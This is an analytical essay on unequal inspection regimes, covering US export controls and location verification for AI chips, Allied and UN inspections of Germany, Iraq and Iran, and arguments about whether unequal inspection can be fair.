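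As of early December 2026 the agreement was not yet in force. WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote* reports that it would take effect after 14 December unless both houses of Congress voted to stop it, and Trump could veto their resolution. He has said his approval depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab countries recognised Israel. The text of the agreement doesn't mention this condition.

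### Three tiers of chip buyers

Reactor buyers can choose among several supplier countries, but advanced AI chips depend on very few companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. American export rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so the United States can set conditions on a sale between two other countries.

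In January 2025 the Biden administration used this leverage in its AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy almost freely. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes were barred from buying almost anything. Every other country had a national cap on computing power. This middle tier included India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025).

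A company in a middle-tier country could get around that country's cap by becoming a "validated end user", which would allow it more than six times the computing power otherwise allowed for the whole country. In return, it had to meet security conditions, report to the US Commerce Department and let American officials review its sites. Firms from the United States and its closest allies could apply for a broader approval to build in most of the world, but they would have had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains.

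American companies would also have faced conditions, but only on what they built abroad, because chips they installed in the United States needed no export licence.

The European Commission objected almost at once that the rule restricted some EU members and not others. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reports that Ned Finkle, a vice president of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips in question, wrote that the rules "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security". In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, partly because, it said, downgrading dozens of countries to second-tier status would damage relations with them. The new administration also had commercial reasons to want more chip sales, so this doesn't prove that resentment ended the rule, but the U.S. government did treat resentment as a drawback of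 its own policy.

### What applied in late 2026

The Commerce Department replaced the three tiers with narrower controls on 19 November 2026. The table shows the rules as they stood in early December, based mainly on Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

| Measure | Status | Effect on buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Three-tier rule | Rescinded | None |
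| Licences for about 40 countries, and for Chinese-owned companies anywhere | In force | Sellers need American permission |
| Licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | In force since 19 November | Sellers need permission, unless the recipient is an American company that reports to Washington |
| New terms for the United Arab Emirates | In force since 19 November | Sellers need permission, unless only pre-approved organisations take part |
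| Control on data centres that serve Chinese companies | In force since 19 November | Data centres everywhere must show who their customers are |
| Chip Security Act | Not yet law | Would require a way to detect diverted chips |

The data-centre control deals with remote access. A Chinese company that can't import advanced chips could rent them over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia, and the old rules didn't clearly forbid this. Sellers now need a licence if they know a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies from China or other embargoed countries. This measure combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, rates about 16,000, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s.

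To avoid being treated as knowing, the seller must collect records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including who ultimately owns or controls those customers. If the data centre refuses, the seller can't simply go ahead with the sale. The duty also continues after delivery. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that chips already installed abroad can need new permission if the data centre later starts serving a restricted customer on this scale.

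This inspection is looser than nuclear safeguards. The IAEA inspects a reactor on behalf of all its members, under an agreement the host government has signed. Here a foreign company gives records to an American supplier, which must show them to an American agency, and the foreign company's government may have no part in the exchange. It is also unclear whether the agency has the authority to require this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department used to say its rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, and had asked Congress for a law to extend them.

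When American officials decide on licences for the five countries, they will consider how well each government controls its own exports and how closely it works with them on enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. The rule's stated reason for singling out the five is "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". But risk doesn't fully explain who needs a licence. A Malaysian company that orders chips for a data centre in Johor needs one, while an American company building next door is exempt if it files monthly reports, a condition that Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes. The American company may be easier for Washington to punish, which is a practical reason to trust it more, but the Malaysian company could be just as honest.

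### Checking where a chip is

American officials also visit foreign buyers to see whether goods are where the licence says. These end-use checks need the host government's co-operation. In October 2022 the United States warned that it might restrict exports to companies whose governments prevented such checks (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *new export controls on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing items to china*). That December it took about two dozen Chinese companies off its list of unverified buyers after China's commerce ministry helped arrange checks. China thus accepted inspections on its own territory when refusal could have cut off its companies' supplies.

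Inspection visits are slow, and a smuggler can move a server in an afternoon. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, in a version that didn't make location tracking or remote shut-off compulsory, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). That version includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's premises as one option. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that a buyer who knows when auditors are coming can move the evidence first. The criticism is fair, and the IAEA makes some of its visits unannounced for the same reason.

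Another option is for the chip to answer signals from servers whose locations are known. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

*greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2*

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore queries a chip and gets an answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away and can't be in Beijing, which is about three times as far. The owner can slow the answer down but can't speed it up. The chip must also sign its answer with a secret key, or another machine could reply in its place. Even a perfect location check wouldn't reveal who was renting the chip remotely, so customer records would still be necessary.

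The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that tracking was feasible (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). In early December, while Congress was preparing to add the bill to its annual defence legislation, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can locate its chips for American government audits (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Those customers may therefore have to accept location checks even if the bill fails.

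### How buyers and China have responded

Shortly before the November rule, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to report their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Domestic reporting is easier for a country to accept than admitting American auditors, and better controls could help its companies get licences. The threat of penalties may also have mattered, since the US government says it could restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

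China has been more suspicious. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed location checks, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, contained "backdoors" that would allow tracking or remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that it did. The regulator had an interest in steering buyers towards Chinese chips, but a government could reasonably worry about hardware that sends information to a rival power.

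In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed the United States to consider sales of the H200, a more powerful chip, to China case by case. The conditions in the Federal Register limited shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what American customers received, and required buyers to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under these licences. Congress may pass the Chip Security Act together with the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of next-generation chips to China for at least 18 months.

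A ban on chip sales may slow Chinese AI companies, but it gives up leverage that could be used to obtain inspections. A country has nothing to gain by admitting inspectors if it expects to get no chips either way. China had a reason to help with end-use checks in 2022 because its companies could still buy some goods afterwards.

### When the leverage fails

Supplier conditions have worked best when the buyer wanted the technology badly, had few other sources and could satisfy the supplier without giving up a major security interest. All three were true of the Emirates in 2009 but not of India, which spent decades building its own reactors instead.

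Domestic substitutes are a particular problem because refusing to sell encourages them. Brazil designed its own centrifuges partly because foreigners would not supply them, and then used the secrecy of the design as a reason to limit inspections. Something similar could happen with chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think that secret factories can't yet make the most advanced AI chips, because the factories would have to be so large and complex. But China already makes AI chips openly, and no American condition of sale applies to them unless they depend on American technology.

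Suppliers can reply to buyers who call the terms unequal that no country has to sell a reactor or a chip to anyone, and that a seller whose product could help make a weapon has good reason to check how the buyer uses it. This argument is fairly strong for chips, since no treaty promises access to them. It is weaker for nuclear trade, because Article IV of the NPT commits suppliers to co-operate with members that meet their own obligations, though it doesn't oblige any particular country to sell enrichment technology. The argument also justifies only conditions that reduce the danger of misuse. Requiring Saudi Arabia to recognise Israel, for example, would not make Saudi centrifuges easier to monitor.

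The reply also does not explain why two similar buyers should get different terms. The Emirates gave up enrichment and accepted the Additional Protocol, while Saudi Arabia may be allowed to enrich without the protocol, even though its crown prince has said he would match an Iranian bomb. The Emirati government anticipated this in an agreed minute to its 2009 deal, in which the United States promises it terms no less favourable than those given to any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. If the Saudi agreement takes effect, Abu Dhabi can ask to renegotiate.

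## What happened when inspections were imposed on defeated or sanctioned states?

Germany in 1919 and Iraq in 1991 had less choice about inspections than any buyer of reactors or chips. Both had lost wars that ended before the winners had occupied the country or destroyed all its weapons, and the winners sent inspectors to supervise the destruction of the remaining weapons. Iran is a mixed case because it negotiated its inspection terms in 2015, but under heavy sanctions.

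Imposed inspections are rare. Tanner (1992), in *From Versailles to Baghdad*, explains that a victor who occupies the whole country doesn't need them, while one who has won only a limited war may be unable to enforce them. He also argues that because they are coercive, they don't turn into lasting agreements.

### Germany after 1919

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and the navy to 15,000. It also banned submarines, tanks, poison gas and military aircraft. The Allies drafted these terms without Germany, which could only comment on them afterwards.

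Three Inter-Allied Commissions of Control, for the army, navy and air force, supervised Germany's disarmament. Under the articles reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*, their members could go "to any point whatever in German territory" as often as they wished. Germany had to give them the documents they asked for, supply the labour to destroy its weapons, and pay for the commissions. The official bill was about 28.8 million gold marks. Time's *Momentous Transition*, published when the inspectors left, put the cost at $15 million, roughly twice as much.

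The commissions had broad powers but few staff. Burns and Urquidi (1968), in *Disarmament in Perspective*, a study for the American arms control agency, report that the military commission had 337 officers and about 700 enlisted men to inspect a country full of barracks, depots and arms factories. The commissions also couldn't punish anyone, so if a factory manager turned inspectors away, they had to ask the Allied governments to pressure the German government.

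Inspectors had trouble deciding what counted as a weapon. The treaty told Germany to surrender "war material", and a British general on the military commission wondered whether that included field kitchens and lorries. Another reported that machines for making sporting rifles and military rifles were practically the same. Nitrogen compounds could become either fertiliser or gunpowder.

German officials delayed inspections more than they openly refused them. The government assigned liaison officers to accompany the inspectors, but some of these officers failed to turn up, which gave barracks commanders an excuse to keep their gates shut. Naval inspectors complained in January 1921 that obstruction had almost stopped the destruction of war material. Crowds stoned Allied vehicles in two Bavarian towns in 1922, but Burns and Urquidi treat such violence as exceptional.

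Most of the disarmament still took place. By August 1921 the German army was down to 100,000 men, stocks of arms and ammunition were down to treaty levels, and the government had abolished conscription. But the armed forces were also secretly evading the treaty. The army made contact with the Soviet Union by 1921 and signed a preliminary contract in March 1922 for the Junkers company to build aircraft there. The navy subsidised a design office in the Netherlands that kept up Germany's skills in building submarines. The army also preserved the functions of its banned General Staff by spreading them across other departments.

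Burns and Urquidi conclude from captured German documents that the inspectors missed no important evasion inside Germany, although many details escaped them. That is a surprisingly good record for so small a staff, but Burns and Urquidi point out that people who break treaties may not write documents for historians to find. The inspectors also had no right of access outside Germany, so they could not inspect the work in the Soviet Union, which became public only in 1926.

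### How the inspections in Germany ended

The Allies disagreed about the reasons for Germany's violations. In 1920 the British and Italian prime ministers thought that a weak German government was doing what it could, and preferred to give it more time. The French thought it was acting in bad faith, and they wanted to occupy territory. The inspectors' findings could not settle the matter, because the heads of the inspection teams were divided in the same way.

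In January 1923 France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, because Germany had fallen behind on reparations. Germany stopped co-operating with French and Belgian inspectors, and the British inspectors agreed not to make visits without them. Inspectors made three visits that year. After a change of government in France and an Allied ultimatum, Germany accepted a general inspection, and from September 1924 the inspectors made almost 800 visits in six weeks. They found that Germany had not corrected most of its earlier breaches and had committed new ones. The Auckland Star's *Arms in Germany* (1925) reported the inspection commission's charges of secret arms stores and hidden military training for young people.

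The Allies had been due to leave the northern Rhineland in January 1925 but had stayed because of Germany's violations. In June they gave Germany a list of thirteen violations and promised to leave once it had corrected them. Krupp began demolishing its great gun works on 20 October. The Allies decided in November to withdraw even though a few points were unresolved, and their last troops left the zone at the end of January 1926. Germany made little further progress that year.

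Britain was impatient to finish, and the Allies dissolved the military commission on 31 January 1927, although a dispute over fortifications on Germany's eastern border was still unresolved. In theory the League of Nations took over, but nobody asked it to inspect Germany and it never did so.

### The promise of general disarmament

The Allies had presented German disarmament as more than a punishment. The treaty's military section, *Part V. Military, Naval and Air Clauses* (1919), opens by saying that Germany would observe the limits to make possible "the initiation of a general limitation of the armaments of all nations". When the German delegation objected to disarming alone, the Allies replied that the terms were the "first steps" towards a general reduction, but that Germany must go first. According to the U.S. State Department's *Chapter I.—Effectives and cadres of the German Army (Art.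 159 to 163)*, their reason was that Germany had forced everyone else to build up their armaments.

Germany's former enemies had announced a disarmament goal for themselves with no deadline or inspectors, much as the five nuclear-weapon states later did in Article VI of the NPT. France would not reduce its forces without better guarantees of its security, and according to Tanner this held up the League's disarmament talks for a decade. A world conference opened in 1932 but produced no agreement.

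German governments argued that their own disarmament was therefore unjust, or even no longer binding. Hitler used the argument when he took Germany out of the conference in 1933, and again in March 1935, when he reintroduced conscription and announced that the army would more than triple in size.

The German army was already dealing with the Soviet Union in 1921, when the other powers had had little time to disarm, so their broken promise to do so doesn't explain why Germany began to cheat. It does help to explain why Germany later faced so little resistance. Burns and Urquidi believe that the argument that the promise had been broken prepared people for the end of the military terms, especially in Britain and the United States. By 1935, many of those who would have had to enforce the limits half agreed that they were unfair. That June, Britain signed a naval agreement with Germany that in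 effect cancelled the treaty's naval limits.

### Iraq after 1991

The UN Security Council set terms for Iraq in Resolution 687 of April 1991, after an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. Iraq had to give up all chemical and biological weapons, all ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 km, and everything it could use to make nuclear weapons. It had 15 days to declare what it possessed. Inspectors would then supervise the destruction or removal of the weapons, and other inspectors would monitor Iraqi industry indefinitely to prevent Iraq from rebuilding them.

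As an incentive, the resolution provided that the ban on buying Iraqi oil would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament. Like the Treaty of Versailles, it presented one country's disarmament as a step towards a wider goal, in this case a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Egypt has since pursued the same goal without success.

The IAEA dealt with Iraq's nuclear programme. The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), staffed by experts on loan from national governments, to deal with Iraq's other banned weapons programmes. UNSCOM could inspect any site, including ones that Iraq had not declared. It flew its own helicopters, borrowed an American U-2 spy plane, and installed cameras and sensors at factories.

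UNSCOM's basic method resembled nuclear accounting. Inspectors asked foreign suppliers what they had sold to Iraq, then subtracted whatever Iraq could show it had used or destroyed. This worked well for large objects. UNSCOM eventually accounted for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles that Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union.

Iraq resisted inspections from the start. In June 1991 soldiers fired warning shots when nuclear inspectors photographed lorries taking away equipment for enriching uranium. That September Iraqi guards held a team of inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors refused to give back documents on the nuclear weapons programme.

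Iraq's decision in the summer of 1991 to secretly destroy much of what it had not declared caused more lasting trouble than any of these confrontations. It did this without inspectors present and often without proper records, so when it admitted the destruction the following year, it could not prove how much it had destroyed. Inspectors had already caught it lying and had little reason to take its word.

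UNSCOM, the UN inspection body, was right about Iraq's biological weapons programme. For four years Iraq denied having one, although it had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. It admitted to making biological agents in July 1995, after UNSCOM confronted it with the discrepancy. It admitted to putting them into bombs and missile warheads only after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan that August.

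By the end of 1998, UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agent and Iraq's main biological weapons plant. The IAEA had removed all the weapon-usable nuclear material and had found no sign that Iraq could still make more. Despite the government's hostility, inspectors had destroyed far more Iraqi chemical weapons than the coalition's bombing had.

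### Spying and the collapse of 1998

UNSCOM depended on a few governments, especially the US government, for intelligence and specialist equipment. Some dependence was unavoidable, since the UN had no satellites and Iraq was moving documents ahead of the inspectors. UNSCOM began to intercept Iraqi radio traffic to find out how the concealment worked.

In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used these operations to listen to Iraqi military communications for its own purposes. American officials answered that they had been helping the inspectors find what Iraq was hiding. Both could be true, because the security services that hid the documents also guarded Saddam, and anyone who learned how they worked would learn something about where to find him. For years Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying, partly to keep them out of sensitive buildings. The accusation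 had seemed self-serving, but the reports made it look at least partly correct.

In 1997 Iraq ordered the American members of the UN weapons inspection teams to leave and closed the presidential palaces to the rest. The UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, negotiated access to the palaces in February 1998, with diplomats accompanying the inspectors. In August Iraq stopped co-operating with new inspections, and in October it stopped the monitoring as well. It agreed to co-operate again in November under the threat of air strikes, but a month later Richard Butler, the head of the UN inspection commission, UNSCOM, reported that Iraq was still obstructing his teams. The UN withdrew the inspectors on 16 December, and American and British aircraft began bombing that night. No UN weapons inspectors returned for almost four years.

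The incentive in Resolution 687 had become much weaker before this. In March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said the United States disagreed with countries that wanted to lift sanctions once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. An American veto could keep the sanctions in place whatever the inspectors reported. Iraq therefore had reason to doubt that co-operating would gain it much, although it had been hiding weapons since 1991 and would probably have hidden some things anyway.

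### The inspectors return

The Security Council tried to repair the arrangement in Resolution 1284 of December 1999. It replaced UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees rather than staff on loan from governments. The resolution also offered Iraq a smaller and faster reward. If Iraq co-operated for 120 days after monitoring was working again, the Council intended to suspend sanctions for 120 days at a time. France, Russia and China abstained, and Iraq refused to admit the inspectors.

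Iraq agreed to readmit inspectors in September 2002, when the United States was openly preparing to invade. Two months later, all 15 members of the UN Security Council voted for Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm. Inspectors could go anywhere without notice, including the presidential palaces, and could interview scientists in private or outside Iraq. The Council warned of "serious consequences" if Iraq failed to comply.

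UNMOVIC began work on 27 November 2002 under Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA. In less than four months it made 731 inspections at 411 sites and found a handful of empty chemical warheads. It also established that a new Iraqi missile could fly slightly farther than 150 km, and supervised the destruction of about 70 of these missiles before it left. The IAEA reported in March that it had no evidence of a revived nuclear programme.

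Blix had good access but not what he considered full co-operation. He told the Council in January that Iraq still did not seem to have genuinely accepted the disarmament demanded of it. His best-known example concerned chemical bombs. Iraq had declared that it used 19,500 of them against Iran in the 1980s, but an air force document that inspectors had found in 1998 gave a figure of 13,000:

*19,500 declared as used − 13,000 recorded as dropped = 6,500 unaccounted for*

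Those bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Blix cautioned that the gap did not prove the bombs still existed, but American and British leaders often treated such gaps as evidence of hidden weapons. In March 2003 Blix asked for some more months. The inspectors left on 18 March, and the invasion began two days later.

After the invasion, when the United States controlled Iraq, it sent its own search team, the Iraq Survey Group, with more than a thousand staff. The group's 2004 report concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and had no nuclear weapons programme after that year. Soldiers found chemical shells left over from before 1991, many of them corroded, but nobody found the stockpiles that the invasion was meant to remove. The report also judged that Saddam wanted to restart some of the weapons programmes once sanctions ended, and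 that he had left his enemies unsure whether Iraq still had such weapons mainly to deter Iran.

The inspections had therefore worked much better than almost anyone believed at the time. But they had not convinced the governments whose doubts they were supposed to settle, partly because inspectors can't prove that something doesn't exist, and partly because Iraq behaved as if it had something to hide.

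### Iran's negotiated terms

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to accept inspections well beyond its NPT duties in return for relief from sanctions. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and to keep only a small stock of it. It also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally and to let the IAEA visit its enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow daily, monitor its production of centrifuge parts for 20 years, and monitor its uranium ore concentrate for 25 years.

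The negotiators also set a time limit for arguments over undeclared sites:

1. The IAEA asks for access and explains its concern. Iran can propose another way to answer it.
2. If they have not agreed within 14 days of the request, a commission of the parties has 7 days to advise on a solution.
3. Iran then has 3 days to carry it out.

The commission had eight members, including Iran and the European Union, and five votes were enough, so the Western members could outvote Iran, Russia and China together. The deal also gave Iran some protection by generally limiting inspectors to people from countries that had diplomatic relations with Iran, which ruled out Americans, and by stating that its terms set no precedent for other states.

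The deal with Iran differed from the German and Iraqi arrangements in that Iran had signed it and most of the extra duties had an end date. But the sanctions were a large part of why Iran signed, and none of the other parties accepted similar checks in return.

In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal with Iran and began to restore American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal. He objected that the deal's limits would expire and that it did not cover missiles. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then exceeded them step by step, and stopped allowing the deal's additional inspections in February 2021. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg.

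### Attacks on inspected sites

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that Israel's attack, which began on 13 June, prevented the visit. The IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any nuclear material.

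The United States joined the attack later that month. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending co-operation (Vesti Kavkaza, *Moscow, Tehran, Beijing name condition for IAEA operations resumption in Iran*). But by November, according to the IAEA (2025), inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the strikes had not hit. The second war, which began on 28 February 2026, ended most of that work.

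Since then inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power plant. In September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. In November the IAEA asked for "incremental steps" towards normal inspections (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Two days later Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out visits to the damaged sites until the war was permanently over and the other side had met Iran's conditions (La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026)). He suggested that the agency wanted to learn how well American weapons had worked.

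Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, made a more serious version of this argument to the Board. *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats* (2026), published by Al-Ahed News, an outlet of Iran's ally Hezbollah, reports that he asked whether information from inspections could help an enemy plan new strikes. After UNSCOM, this worry is plausible. It applies most clearly to the enriched uranium, whose location an attacker would want to know. It is a much less convincing reason to keep inspectors out of undamaged plants whose locations are already public.

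The United States, France, Germany and Britain replied that a state cannot unilaterally suspend its safeguards agreement. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) reports that they also complained that inspectors had lost track of the uranium for about 18 months. Najafi claimed that Iran had a right to suspend its obligations but had not yet used it. Russia and China sided with Iran in a joint statement, which made full inspections conditional on an end to the fighting and guarantees against further attacks. The IAEA says that it cannot rule out diversion, but the Iraqi case is a warning against treating that uncertainty as proof.

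### Disarming a state that does not consent

| | Germany | Iraq | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Anywhere in the country, on paper | Anywhere in the country, with repeated standoffs | Daily at enrichment sites under the 2015 deal; only Bushehr since February 2026 |
| Findings | Most arms destroyed; secret work at home and abroad | Large programmes found and destroyed; no stockpiles left by 2003 | Compliance until 2019, then growing breaches; uranium stock unverified since June 2025 |
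| Co-operation | Delay and evasion, better when a reward was close | Poor until the threat of invasion | Good while the deal held, then less and less |
| Duration | 1920–27 | 1991–98 and 2002–03 | Extra measures, 2016–21 |

Germany and Iraq both lost most of their banned weapons under inspections that their governments never accepted as right. Inspections can therefore be effective without a state's consent, at least for a time. But other governments have to keep up the pressure, and they get tired of it or disagree with each other. Britain wanted to leave Germany long before France did. Russia and France looked for a way to end the sanctions on Iraq while the United States tried to keep them. Iraq let the inspectors back in only when an army was gathering on its borders, a threat that the Security Council could not have repeated every few years.

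Pressure also works badly if the inspected government expects it to continue even after it complies. The Allies got more compliance from Germany in the autumn of 1925, when they offered to evacuate the Rhineland, than in most of the preceding years, and they kept their promise. Iraq had no such assurance from Washington. Iran received sanctions relief in 2016 and lost much of it two years later while it was still complying, which will make it harder to persuade Tehran to trust any similar American promise. This is only part of the explanation in each case. German progress stopped soon after the Allies delivered the reward, and Saddam may have feared Iran more than he wanted to sell oil.

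Some of the controls in Tanner's study lasted much longer. Finland did not free itself of all the military restrictions in its 1947 peace treaty until 1990. West Germany accepted limits on its rearmament from 1954, and the last of them ended in 1986. An agency of the Western European Union checked that it complied. These limits were unequal, because they applied only to West Germany and protected the victors' advantage in technology. But the victors had come to want German soldiers for their common defence, and West Germany was a member of the alliance whose agency inspected it.

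## When, if ever, is unequal inspection fair?

West Germany's arms limits lasted three decades although they bound no other member of its alliance, so an unequal rule can last a long time without being fair. The usual objection to such rules starts from Article 2(1) of the UN Charter, which bases the organisation on "the principle of the sovereign equality of all its Members". This formally gives Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, the same standing as China.

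Equal standing means that no state may make law for another or judge it without its consent, but states can still have different duties. *A political theory of state equality* bases equal standing on respect for politics as a valuable human activity, which states support even when they are neither democratic nor especially just. If that is right, disliking a government is not enough to justify inspecting its country more closely than others.

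### Special rights for great powers

The same Charter gives five states permanent seats on the Security Council and a veto. Smaller countries objected at the founding conference in San Francisco in 1945, but the great powers made clear there would be no United Nations without the veto. An Australian proposal to narrow it lost 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions.

The international lawyer Gerry Simpson calls this kind of arrangement "legalised hegemony". *Great powers and outlaw states* (Simpson, 2004) traces how a legal order based on sovereign equality has made room for great powers since the early nineteenth century. Simpson defines legalised hegemony there, and again in *Great Powers and Outlaw States Redux* (Simpson, 2012), as an order in which a powerful elite of states treat one another roughly as equals and minor powers recognise the elite's superior status as a political fact. That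 status produces constitutional privileges, rights and duties. Simpson also studies the opposite category, "outlaw states", which receive less than full equality. In inspection regimes, the five nuclear-weapon states are an example of the elite, and Iraq after 1991 is an example of an outlaw state.

Simpson's definition describes how privileges arise but doesn't justify them. A government can recognise that nobody will force the United States to open its reactors to inspectors, but not believe that it deserves to keep them closed. Great powers also don't always get their way. At the 1907 peace conference in The Hague, Brazil's delegate, Ruy Barbosa, led the opposition to a world court on which the great powers would have permanent judges while other countries took turns, and the plan failed.

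Some writers doubt that fairness is the right standard for weapons. Hudson Institute's *Haves and Have Nots* observes that governments often argue about nuclear weapons in moral terms, but seem not to have done so over other gaps in military technology. Most of those gaps came from differences in wealth and skill, whereas the NPT forbids most states to acquire nuclear weapons and subjects them to inspections to make sure they don't, so those states can reasonably ask for a justification.

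### Consent

One justification for unequal inspection is that the inspected state agreed to it. The Permanent Court of International Justice took this view of a much harsher treaty, the Treaty of Versailles, in 1923. The treaty had opened Germany's Kiel Canal to foreign ships, but Germany had turned away the *Wimbledon*, a steamship carrying arms to Poland. The court ruled against Germany and held that a state exercises its sovereignty when it accepts such a duty.

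That reasoning is hard to apply to a treaty that Germany signed under threat of invasion. Today, Article 52 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if one side obtained it by threatening or using force in breach of the UN Charter. Developing countries wanted the article to cover economic and political pressure too, but they got only a separate declaration condemning it. A government that admits inspectors to escape sanctions, or because it can't get reactor fuel otherwise, has therefore usually given legally valid consent.

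It may also be unclear what the state agreed to. In a note in *Nuclear Proliferation and Nuclear Entitlement*, Lee (1995) considers the argument that states accepted nuclear inequality by signing the NPT. He replies that they may have agreed only to a strict interpretation of the treaty, not a looser one. A government that expected the five nuclear-weapon states to disarm did not clearly consent to permanent inspections while those states kept their weapons.

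A state's consent gives it a strong reason to keep its word but does little to show that the terms are fair, since a bad bargain can still be binding. Consent also can't justify any demands on India, which never signed the treaty.

### Consequences

Joseph Nye, an American political scientist who had run non-proliferation policy in the Carter administration, defended the treaty on different grounds in a 1985 article, "NPT: The Logic of Inequality". Lee connects Nye's reasoning with the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they didn't know what their position in society would be. Applied to states, the test is whether a government would accept the NPT without knowing whether it would represent the United States or Jordan.

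Nye thought it might. In a column for the Taipei Times (2005), he argued that countries judging impartially could accept unequal possession of nuclear weapons under certain conditions:

- The weapons are only for self-defence.
- Their owners take special steps to make their use less likely.
- The weapons help to preserve the independence of all states and do not serve imperial expansion.
- The owners reduce their arsenals as political conditions allow.

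He believed the NPT came close to meeting these conditions. He also argued that a state's decision to build a bomb is not purely its own business, because it exposes people in other countries to accidents, to theft by terrorists and to the chance that a neighbour will copy it, as India followed China and Pakistan followed India. Those people may refuse to bear the risk.

One objection is that the existing arsenals impose the same risks on everyone. Nye answered that complete disarmament would reward states that cheated, most likely closed authoritarian ones, so the practical alternative to a few nuclear powers was many nuclear powers. In his last column on the subject, *Will we see more nuclear proliferation?* in The Jordan Times, he called that alternative "anarchic equality" and thought most states feared it more than they minded the inequality.

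Some critics of Nye's argument think more nuclear powers would make the world safer, because no state would dare attack another. Nye replied that this assumes perfectly rational leaders and reliable control of the weapons. *The Myth of Just Nuclear Deterrence* (2023) argues that Nye's conditions for just deterrence can no longer be met, and that states need to replace nuclear deterrence with something more ethical and durable.

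Even if Nye is right about who should have nuclear weapons, his argument only supports inspecting the states that don't have them, and gives no reason to exempt the five nuclear powers recognized by the NPT. The best consequentialist reason for exempting them is the cost of inspections that would reveal little. But Nye's conditions concern how the nuclear powers behave, and the NPT gives nobody a right to check. Other governments must largely trust that the five are meeting the conditions that would make their privilege moral.

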